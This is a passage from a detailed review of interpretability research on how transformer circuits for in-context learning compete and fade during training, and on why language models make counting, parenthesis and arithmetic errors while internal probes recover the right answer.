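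The researchers built sharing, competition and a final preference for the hybrid into this model, so the rise and fall of in-context learning in it is unsurprising. The prediction for μ = 0 is a better test. To remove the disadvantage of imperfect matching, they made the relevant image in the prompt identical to the final image instead of using another drawing of the same character. They still used 20 drawings of each character across the dataset, so the hybrid's task was no easier. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer networks from the 2023 study, although it fades so slowly in those networks that it had not fully disappeared in the unmodified runs either.

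### Whether a faded circuit is still there

In-context learning might remain inside a network even when it no longer controls the output. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) examines this with *in-context linear regression*, where a prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear rule and the network must predict the next output. A network trained on a limited set of rules first improved on new rules, then got worse as it memorised the training set. Removing the memorised information from its parameters recovered about half of the performance it had lost on new rules.

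This could mean that a latent general circuit was still present. But *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require two circuits. It argues that the general solution to this kind of task is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, as the first few terms of a series approximate a complicated curve. A network learning to memorise the rules therefore passes close to the general solution. If so, removing memorised detail would move the network back towards the general solution even if it had never contained a separate general circuit.

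The image-labelling network is harder to explain this way, because the layer exchanges showed that some of its heads changed roles. Fading may have different causes in the two tasks.

### Four strategies for Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied which strategy a transformer uses to predict *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state chains. To predict the next state, the model could either estimate the probabilities from the prompt or identify which training chain had produced the prompt and recall that chain's probabilities. Either approach could use only how often each state occurs, or also which state tends to follow which.

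Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of these four strategies reproduced the network's predictions almost perfectly. The weights they fitted on training chains also predicted how well the network would do on new ones. In a run with 64 chains, the network began to estimate transitions from the prompt and later went back to recalling stored chains. They say it went back because recall had a lower training loss. Their average combines the strategies' probabilities, so most of their evidence concerns behaviour and doesn't establish that four circuits exist.

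In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average.

| Information used | Estimate from the prompt | Recall a training chain |
|---|---|---|
| State frequencies | The first attention layer averages the states, and its MLP turns the average into a prediction | The same average, combined with the current state, retrieves a stored chain |
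| Transitions | An induction head averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state | The second attention layer averages information about all neighbouring pairs, and its MLP retrieves a stored chain |

The two circuits that use transitions share a first layer that attends to the previous state, but they use the second layer differently. In the image-labelling network, the circuits shared the second layer instead. To test the recall circuit, Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain, but replaced the second attention layer's average with the average from a sequence produced by another chain. The network then made predictions for the chain that the copied average came from.

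All the networks first estimated state frequencies. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they then learned to recall those chains, first from state frequencies and then gradually from transitions. With more chains, they suddenly formed an induction head instead. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, recall eventually replaced the induction head, which is the Markov-chain version of fading in-context learning. Above 7,000 chains, the induction head seems to last.

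### A race at 94 chains and a bottleneck near 7,000

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising more chains takes longer. If the prediction is a mixture of two circuits' probabilities,

p = g·p₁ + (1 − g)·p₂,

training raises g whenever the first circuit gives the correct state a higher probability than the second. The correction each circuit receives is also proportional to its share of the mixture. With g at 0.9, the first circuit's corrections have a weight of 0.9 and the second's have a weight of 0.1, so an early lead can keep the other circuit from developing.

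Near the threshold, with 94 chains, 64 runs differed only in the networks' starting weights. The induction head formed early in some runs and had not formed after 50,000 steps in the others.

Two interventions supported the explanation. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention, without changing what the network computes on a given input, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the second MLP which chain had produced the sequence made memorising faster and raised the threshold tenfold. The first result is cleaner evidence for a race, because the second intervention also gave the network information it wouldn't normally have.

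The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. The time from the appearance of the induction head until recall took over grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples that time. No experiment can run long enough to show that an induction head lasts forever. Extrapolating the share of chains that networks memorised gave a lower estimate of the threshold, 5,000.

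To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network with only the recall circuit. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of states hardly changed the threshold, but removing a layer from the part that turns the average into a prediction lowered it by a factor of ten. The network can therefore recognise more chains than it can store probabilities for. With enough chains and a large enough vector for the average, this circuit also learned to estimate transitions from the prompt, so a network could generalise to new chains without an induction head.

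### Fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice of strategy without referring to circuits. They treat training as weighing evidence for two strategies, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises. After N training steps on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ·Nʳ·ΔL(D) − C(D).

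Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's training loss is, C is a penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and r are constants, with r between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The memorising strategy has to store every task, so C grows with D.

Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, which favours the general strategy. The first term grows with N and eventually outweighs the penalty. The switch happens at

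N\* = (C/(γΔL))^(1/r).

If r is 0.5, doubling the ratio of C to ΔL makes the general strategy last four times as long. If the two strategies have almost the same training loss, ΔL is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

With three fitted constants for each type of task, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs on a simplified version of the Markov task, on linear regression and on classification. The predicted odds, converted to probabilities, correlated at 0.98 or more with how close the networks' outputs were to the memorising strategy. The formula also explains why this takeover is the reverse of grokking. In modular addition, both circuits fit the training examples, so the simplicity of their parameters can decide between them. Here memorising gives a lower training loss, and after enough training that advantage outweighs simplicity.

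The formula gives one answer for each combination of N and D, but near 94 chains Gibson and colleagues found two outcomes under identical conditions. They also moved the threshold by slowing one circuit's learning, which changes neither strategy's final loss nor its complexity. Refitting the constants might account for the new threshold, but not for why identical runs differ. The trade-off between fit and complexity therefore describes the broad pattern well, while the race between the circuits explains which one gets established near the boundary.

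### When sharing a part leads to cooperation

Rival circuits that share a layer don't always help each other. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which all the rivals are induction heads. The network had three layers with one attention head each, and any two layers could form an induction head.

| Layers used | Role of layer 1 | Role of layer 2 | Role of layer 3 |
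|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Attends to the previous token | Matches, using layer 1's information | None |
| 1 and 3 | Attends to the previous token | None | Matches, using layer 1's information |
| 2 and 3 | None | Attends to the previous token | Matches, using layer 2's information |

The circuit on layers 1 and 2 cooperates with the circuit on layers 1 and 3, because both use layer 1 in the same way and otherwise use different layers. The circuit on layers 2 and 3 competes with both. It conflicts with the first because it needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while the first needs layer 2 to find matches. It conflicts with the second because the two need layer 3 to read from different places.

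Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and mapped which circuit the network learned. The map had sharp boundaries around the circuit on layers 2 and 3 and a gradual boundary between the two cooperating circuits. Surprisingly, the circuit on layers 1 and 2 seemed to form only when a weight in the circuit on layers 2 and 3 started out large. The researchers suggest that this weight strengthens the circuit on layers 2 and 3, which then suppresses the one on layers 1 and 3. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

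The same rule fits the image-labelling network, where the two strategies used the second layer in the same way and the first layer in different ways. It also explains why in-weights learning only gets in the way in Musat and colleagues' two-layer network. There the memorised associations bypass the induction head completely. The researchers prove that, once those associations are strong, the induction head receives only a fraction

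f + (1 − f)v

of its usual corrections, where f is the share of questions about rare tokens and v is the share of common-token questions with an unusual answer. If both are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19. The induction head then learns mainly from the questions that memorised associations get wrong.

Heads can also start as redundant circuits and become complementary during training. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer networks to predict a token from three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. All three heads first attended to the most informative group. One then moved to the second group while the others compensated, and eventually each head attended to a different group. In a simplified network whose attention weights all started at zero, the heads stayed identical.

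### Copying before suppression in Pythia

During training, language models favor the wrong name before they favor the right one on the two-name task from the GPT-2 study, where the right answer is the name mentioned only once. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three gave the repeated name a higher logit than the right one on most prompts. The smallest model's accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing between the names. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, so the problem could not be seen in the overall loss. All three models later reached nearly perfect accuracy.

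Dahiya and Blondin identified attention heads that made the early errors worse. They replaced the output of these heads with their average output on prompts without a repeated name, and tested the effect on names and sentences they had not used to choose the heads. This raised the logit of the right name relative to that of the repeated name by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models, from smallest to largest. When the researchers substituted another name only in the information these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, the heads promoted the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy names.

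The finished models also contain a head that attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. In the smallest model, this head gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, as accuracy began to recover.

To see how much this head matters, the researchers copied its finished parameters into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

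| Model size | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Share of the total improvement | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's, and the total improvement is the change in this difference from the early checkpoint to the end of training. One head was therefore enough to reverse the models' average preference, but not to produce the full improvement. Without that head, the fully trained models were still 78% to 99% accurate, so other components, possibly including backup heads, also help produce the right name.

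The early errors are not a clear case of interference. Replacing the copying heads' output left the smallest model with almost no average preference between the names, and the larger two still favoured the wrong one. If the copying heads had been masking a strong circuit for the right name, replacing their output should have made the models favour that name.

The change also affected how the models used the second mention of the repeated name. Replacing the smallest model's internal state at that position with random numbers raised the logit difference by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training, so information there first contributed to the error and later to the right answer. Dahiya and Blondin found similar reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, another open language model, but did not establish that the same kinds of heads caused them.

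They also don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated name a strong candidate. The order could also come from the training text. Slowing the copying heads during training, as Gibson and colleagues did with previous-state attention, would help separate these explanations, because suppression should also develop later if it depends on copying.

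## Language-model errors in which the right answer is computed inside

The Pythia models stopped favouring the wrong name as training continued, but fully trained language models can still make simple mistakes, such as adding too few closing parentheses or miscounting the words in a list of ten. Several studies argue that part of the model computes the right answer even when the output is wrong. Most of these studies use small or older open models, because researchers need access to the internal activations and enough errors to study.

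A right answer can fail to reach the output for several reasons. Other circuits may give more support to a wrong answer, or a later component may overwrite the right one. The right answer may also be present in a form that later layers hardly use. Or the model may have no exact circuit, only a collection of rules that together give the right answer too little support. These explanations predict different results from the same experiments.

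| Explanation | Logit lens before the late layers | Strengthening the right circuit | Removing the source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted | Right answer has support but may not lead | Can restore the right answer | Can restore the right answer |
| Overwritten | Right answer leads, then falls | May fail, because the later component can cancel more | Restores the right answer |
| Present but hardly used | Right answer has little support | Changes little | Gives another wrong answer |
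| No exact circuit | Right answer has weak support | There is no complete circuit to strengthen | Gives another wrong answer |

### Many components for closing parentheses

The best evidence for outvoting is the parentheses study by Rai and colleagues. They tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on unfinished code such as `print(str(str(454`, preceded by a comment giving the number to print. Each model has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it only has to choose one token. They treated each number of closing parentheses as a separate sub-task.

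Every model was at least 99% accurate when the code needed one or two closing parentheses. The differences appeared at three and four.

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

To find out which components promote which answer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and of each MLP neuron that noticeably affects the parenthesis tokens. A component got a prompt right if it gave the correct token a logit at least as high as those of the other three parenthesis tokens. If it was at least 70% accurate on more than one sub-task, they counted it as part of a "sound mechanism".

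Few components reached 70%. Of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, 38 did so on one sub-task, three on two sub-tasks, one on three sub-tasks and none on all four. Across the seven models, the only head that reached 70% on all four was head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama. It scored almost 100% on every sub-task, while the whole model averaged 96%. This head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. The comparison slightly favors the head, because it only has to rank four tokens correctly, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

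A high score on a single sub-task is much weaker evidence that a head responds to how deeply the code is nested. A head that always favours the token for four parentheses scores 100% on the four-parenthesis sub-task and 0% on the others. GPT-2 XL's 38 specialised heads therefore may not respond to nesting depth.

Rai and colleagues also measured how selective the components are. They counted a token as promoted if its logit was at least half the highest logit the component gave any token. Most components often failed to promote the right token and often promoted wrong ones. A few nearly always promoted the right token, but none promoted a token only when it was right. The researchers call this *noisy promotion*. The right token has the highest final logit because many components promote it slightly more than other tokens.

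One CodeLlama neuron shows why some of this noise is hard to avoid. When its activation is positive, it promotes the tokens for three and four parentheses and suppresses the token for one. A negative activation reverses these effects. The activation is positive on prompts that need four parentheses and negative on prompts that need one, so the neuron helps in both cases. But because its output pattern is fixed, it can't promote four parentheses without also promoting three.

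### Whether strengthening reveals a mechanism or builds one

The researchers ranked heads first by how many sub-tasks they passed, then by a score combining how often they promoted the right token and how often they avoided wrong ones. Strengthening the top ten heads was enough for GPT-2 XL. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four sub-tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Strengthening neurons instead did little, especially in the smaller models.

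Rai and colleagues conclude that the models had sound mechanisms, but that faulty ones overshadowed them. This is plausible for CodeLlama, which has a head that distinguishes all four cases by itself. It is less clear for GPT-2 XL, which has no such head, because strengthening components that are each incorrect on their own can create a correct procedure.

Suppose one head in a model pushes towards "four" over "three" by 1 when the code needs three parentheses and by 3 when it needs four. The rest of the model favors "three" by 4 in both cases.

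| Code needs | Lead of "three" without the head | Head's push towards "four" | Answer as trained | Head × 2 | Head × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4 | 1 | Three | Three | Four |
| Four | 4 | 3 | Three | Four | Four |

On its own, the head always predicts "four", and the rest of the model always predicts "three", so neither is an exact circuit. Doubling the head's output makes the whole model correct whether the code needs three or four. The head carries information about the nesting, since it favors "four" more strongly when the code needs four. But only the combination is exact, and only when the head's output is multiplied by a number between 4/3 and 4.

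In the real experiments, Rai and colleagues ranked the heads using labelled examples and tuned the multiplier for each model on separate development examples. The test prompts came from the same four templates as the training prompts and differed only in the three-digit number, which doesn't affect the answer. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that the method works on other code. The researchers accept that the synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit. A harder test would keep the same heads and multiplier but use new function names, or parentheses mixed with other brackets.

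The researchers tested general programming ability on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems. With 20 heads strengthened, CodeLlama solved one problem fewer, Pythia one more and Llama2 nine more. Strengthening 20 heads therefore does little harm to general programming ability, though CodeLlama and Pythia got slightly worse with up to 60 strengthened.

Pythia may have redundant circuits. The researchers also ranked its heads by activation patching and compared the top heads from the two rankings. They found two sets of four heads, with no head in common, and strengthening either set raised accuracy to about 100%. But Pythia already got 83% of the four-parenthesis prompts right, and the second set was still running at normal strength while they strengthened the first. The result shows that strengthening either set can correct nearly all the remaining errors. Showing that either set can produce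 the answer without the other would require ablating each in turn.

GPT-2 Small is an unexplained exception. Strengthening failed there but worked in GPT-2 Medium, even though each model has only one head that is at least 70% accurate on four parentheses and their best heads were about equally selective. The method's success must therefore also depend on something that these scores don't measure.

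The gains in arithmetic were smaller. The researchers strengthened 30 heads on problems with numbers and answers up to 500. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication and from 19.9% to 34.8% on division. Llama3-8b gained six percentage points on multiplication and no more than two on the other operations, while GPT-2 XL improved only on division, by four points. Pythia still got about two thirds of the products wrong, so if it has an exact circuit for multiplication, strengthening these heads was not enough to make that circuit control the output.

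### Probes that find the right count

Most of the evidence for overwriting comes from three 2026 studies of counting. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small chat models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

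Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven chat models with 14 to 72 billion parameters the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied letter counting in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

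All three studies found that probes could recover the right count much more often than the models gave it.

- Venkatesh used 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples, and tested the probe on each prompt after fitting it to the other 12. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe explained over 99% of the variance in the count from the first layer onwards.
- Ait Hou and colleagues found that a probe on the last layer gave the true count for 85% to 96% of the lists that the models got wrong. With shuffled labels it was right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the commonest count would have been right for 11% to 26%.
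- Datta and colleagues obtained over 80% accuracy in most layers at the last token of the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

In the list studies, a list with more apples is also a longer prompt, so a probe could get the count from the position of the last token even if the model had not counted anything. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem. One way to separate count from length is to vary the number of apples in a list of fixed length. When Venkatesh replaced one of the ten apples with a banana, all five models failed, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list.

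The letter study has a different weakness. Its probes might do part of the counting themselves, by combining information about individual letters that the model never adds up. Datta and colleagues didn't train probes on random labels, arguing that this was unnecessary because they tested their probes on words that were not in the training set. That test rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't rule out counting by the probe.

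A fourth study, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), has the best-controlled probe. Garcia asked Qwen3-8B how many cats a passage mentions, and varied the passage's length and the number of other animals independently of the number of cats. A probe of the model's activations at the end of the prompt explained 99.3% of the variance in the count and, after rounding, was right 96% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels failed. Length alone can't explain the first probe's success, at least for this model.

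A count that a probe can read may also be accurate only over a limited range. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it predicted about 10 for all of them. An exact counter would need a quantity that keeps growing with the length of the list, and the probe did not detect one.

### What late layers do to the count

Venkatesh attributes the wrong answers to a late MLP that overwrites the correct count with a fixed number. According to the paper's abstract, this pattern holds in all five models, but the detailed results show such an MLP only in the three that miscounted. The two larger Qwen models counted ten apples correctly but missed the banana.

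The three MLPs lie at 85% to 93% of the network's depth. For the list of ten apples, the logit lens gives the leading number just before and just after each MLP.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Before the MLP | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 87.5% | 12 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26 | 92.8% | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 | 85.7% | 7 | 8 |

Llama-3.2-3B is the only model in which the right answer is ranked first and then displaced. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number ranked first before the MLP was 12 for every length tested from 8 to 15 apples, so for ten apples the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. In the Qwen model, the logit lens could show only single digits, so 10 could not have appeared.

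The ablations support the same conclusion. Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero in Llama-3.2-1B and never obtained a correct answer. The model still answered 8 for 9 to 11 apples. Its answer changed from 8 to 16 for 12 and 15 apples, and from the correct 8 to 7 for eight apples. The MLP affects the output, but it was not suppressing a correct answer.

In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the MLP's output with its average on lists of different words gave much better results.

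| Number of apples | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the MLP set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Answer with the MLP's average output | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

When the output was replaced with the average, the model was never off by more than one, although it still got ten apples wrong. The average may have contributed to that error, because the model answers 11 for a list of ten different words. When the output was set to zero, the model was right only for eight apples, but the right answer became more likely relative to the wrong one at every length.

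Other changes to the prompt support the account for this model. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples, the model counted ten of them correctly, and the MLP pushed towards the right answer. When a reworded question led to the right answer, however, the MLP still pushed towards the wrong one, though less strongly. The MLP is therefore one of several influences on the answer, and overwriting seems partial even in the best case. Each condition used only one prompt.

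Datta and colleagues make a similar claim about letters. They tracked the probability of the model's wrong answer minus the probability of the right one, and found that this gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap and the final MLP added about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect came from the final MLP, which added about 7.5 points. They call these components *negative circuits* because they seem to suppress the right answer.

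The measurements don't establish suppression. The researchers averaged over prompts that the models got wrong, where the gap has to be positive at the end. A model that nearly always answers 1 probably also promotes 1 in its last layers when 1 is right. Those layers may supply a default answer when the signal for the count is too weak to override it, which would also fit the probe's lower accuracy at the end of the prompt. Running the same analysis on correctly answered prompts would help distinguish suppression from a default answer.

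### The same mistake with different causes

If a late overwrite were the general cause of counting errors, models that make the same mistake should respond to the same repair. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this on Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B, which often give a neighbouring even number when counting lists with an odd number of items. On lists of common words, Qwen 32B was right every time for ten items and 5% of the time for eleven. Qwen writes 11 as two separate digits, and after a first digit of 1, it gave 2 a probability of 0.885 and 1 a probability of 0.111.

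Other models make different errors. OLMo 32B's wrong answers cluster on a few mid-range numbers, and Llama 70B almost always counts too low. All seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, even though the random strings have about four times as many tokens per item. The common explanation that counting errors occur because the tokenizer splits words into confusing pieces therefore doesn't fit these results.

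The repair multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which reverses it and halves its size. This corrected about 20% of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. In Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. If the MLP's main effect were to overwrite correct counts, the repair should have corrected more answers than it spoiled. Shifting the model's internal state directly could help all three models with odd lengths, but it lowered accuracy on lists they had counted correctly.

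The repair had helped in Qwen, where wrong answers concentrate on neighbouring even numbers, so Ait Hou and colleagues expected almost no benefit in a Mistral model whose errors were more spread out. Instead, it corrected 28% of that model's errors, more than in either Qwen model. Nobody can yet tell from the pattern of mistakes which component, if any, causes them.

Listing the items before giving the total almost eliminated errors in Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B, which then scored between 97% and 100%. But each written item gives the model another run through all its layers, so this result doesn't show that the models had completed the count internally when they answered immediately.

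### A count that the output weights hardly read

Garcia offers a third explanation, in which nothing outvotes or overwrites the count. Let h be the final vector at the end of the prompt and u_k the row of the unembedding matrix for digit k, so that the digit's logit is u_k·h. Suppose the count c is stored along a direction v, so that h = r + cv, where r is everything else. Then

logit(k) = u_k·r + c(u_k·v).

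If u_k·v is zero for every digit, the second term disappears and changing the count has no direct effect on any digit's logit, even though a probe would easily read the count.

Garcia measured the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the rows for the number tokens in Qwen3-8B, where 0 means a right angle. Its average absolute value was at most 0.032 in every layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. Directions for tokens the model was about to output reached about 0.1.

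The count is not quite invisible. Four estimates of its direction in the last layers gave cosines of 0.011, 0.016, 0.038 and 0.040, and the last two are about three times the random level. Later layers can also convert the count into support for a digit. On one set of prompts, the logit lens ranked the right number above the other numbers 41.6% of the time at layer 26, so the model does convert some of the count.

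Several interventions tested the explanation. One took the answer from a probe. Another retrained only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9, and a third retrained parts of the attention layers with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights.

| Intervention | Accuracy choosing among nine digits | Accuracy writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| A probe supplies the answer | 98.7% | 96.0% |
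| Retrained digit rows | 60.7% | 0% |
| Retrained attention | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The nine rows contain only 36,864 parameters, so the information they need must already have been in the final vector. In a control experiment, training the rows on sums such as "3 + 4 = 7" lowered counting accuracy from 24.5% to 18.0%, while training them on counting raised it to 51.5%, which shows that they had to be trained to read out the count specifically.

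The model scored 0% in free writing because, without a restriction to digits, it tends to continue with a space, a line break or punctuation. Making the digit rows three times as large, without changing their directions, raised accuracy over the whole vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%, about what the model scored in the same test when it could choose only digits. Part of the apparent counting failure is therefore a failure to start the answer with a number. The unmodified model's accuracy in free writing also varied with the prompt format and the length allowed, from 0.1% to 38.8%.

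Retraining attention works best but gives the weakest evidence about the original model. It changes millions of parameters using counting examples, so it could have built a new route to the answer instead of repairing an old one. Strengthening heads raises the same doubt, but scaling an existing output leaves much less room to build something new.

### Correct results behind arithmetic errors

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.2 3B had the correct result internally in 56.8% of its arithmetic errors. The researchers looked for the result of each calculation in every layer of the model, using trained probes that assume it represents numbers as a combination of waves.

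| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Errors with the right result in some layer | – | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Such errors as a share of all problems | – | 0.1% | 2.5% | 89% |

The 56.8% is for subtraction, where the model almost never makes a mistake, so it describes about one problem in a thousand. The criterion is also easy to meet, because a correct reading in any of the model's 28 layers counts. If a probe had only a 3% chance of being right in each layer, and the layers were independent, at least one reading would be right 57% of the time. Real layers are far from independent, but the calculation shows that the figure needs a baseline before it can count as evidence that the model computed the right answer internally.

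Multiplication has more errors to study, and its share is only 26.3%. The 94.4% for division is harder to interpret. Either the model computes most quotients correctly and then fails to output them, or the probes do well for another reason. For example, quotients of whole numbers are often small, which would make them easier to guess.

Štefánik and colleagues also removed, one at a time, layers after which a correct probe reading often became incorrect. In division, each of the three removals they tried reduced errors, by 27% to 64%. In multiplication, one of three removals helped, raising accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. These results are better evidence of overwriting than the probe readings, although removing a whole layer changes much else, possibly including the format of the answers.

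In another experiment, they pushed the model's internal state towards the pattern for the right answer, which corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. But they had to know the right answer to do this. The result shows that later layers can use such a pattern when someone supplies it, but not whether the model had already produced it.

Feucht and colleagues' experiment with month questions is more convincing. They copied sums from the model's own failed attempts into addition problems, so the experiment needed no outside knowledge of the answer.

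### When there may be no exact circuit to override

All these accounts depend on some part of the model doing the task correctly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each support a range of possible answers. They studied Llama3-8B in most detail and found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

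In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on an operation, and 91% of these neurons fit at least one simple rule. For example, one neuron active on 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, or when it lies in a certain range.

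The researchers tested the rules by removing neurons. When they removed all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy usually fell less on other problems. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more, as one would expect if each rule adds only a little to the right answer's logit.

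Such a system can make errors in which no circuit computes the right answer. Suppose one rule adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second adds 2 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number from 140 to 165. For 226 − 68, the right answer, 158, gets 5, while 168 and 178 get 4. If the third rule does not respond to this problem, all three numbers tie at 4. Strengthening the other two rules would not break the tie, because each adds the same amount to all three numbers.

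Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit, either because some did not respond when they should have or because they promoted the right number too weakly. The researchers measured only support for the right answer. Stronger support for wrong answers could matter as much, by outweighing the support for the right one.

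A bag of heuristics can also be exact. Rules for the size of a result and for its last digit can together identify a single number, as several frequencies do in modular addition. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J may partly describe the same neurons, since a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 fits both a simple rule and a wave with a period of 10. The two descriptions differ mainly in whether the rules combine into a procedure that works on all inputs, and Llama3-8B's errors show that in this model they don't.

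To see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, the researchers examined Pythia-6.9B at checkpoints from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, so the model already depended on the heuristics at the first one. It was also already good at arithmetic by then, so the researchers could have missed an earlier change of method.

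The experiment is also badly suited to finding a latent exact circuit. Nikankin and colleagues selected components for their effect on problems the models answered correctly, then removed them to see whether those answers changed. Neither step would detect a circuit that computes the right result but has little influence on the output. To find one, researchers would have to start from the problems the model gets wrong.

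## Does a correct but overridden circuit count as competence?

Suppose a language model contains a circuit that computes the right product on problems where the model outputs a wrong one. We could say that the model can multiply but something stops it from showing this, or that it can't multiply and only contains a part that can. The difference matters in practice because a model that can already multiply may need only a small repair, while one that can't has to learn how.

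### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the actual use of it. People begin sentences badly, lose track and change plans midway, so their speech doesn't directly show the rules they know. Linguistic theory therefore describes an ideal speaker, free from limits of memory and attention. Chomsky added that speakers may be unaware of the rules they follow or describe them wrongly.

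Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses examples from psychology to argue that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. In experiments, they look longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

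The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee can't speak English, but perhaps only because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax.

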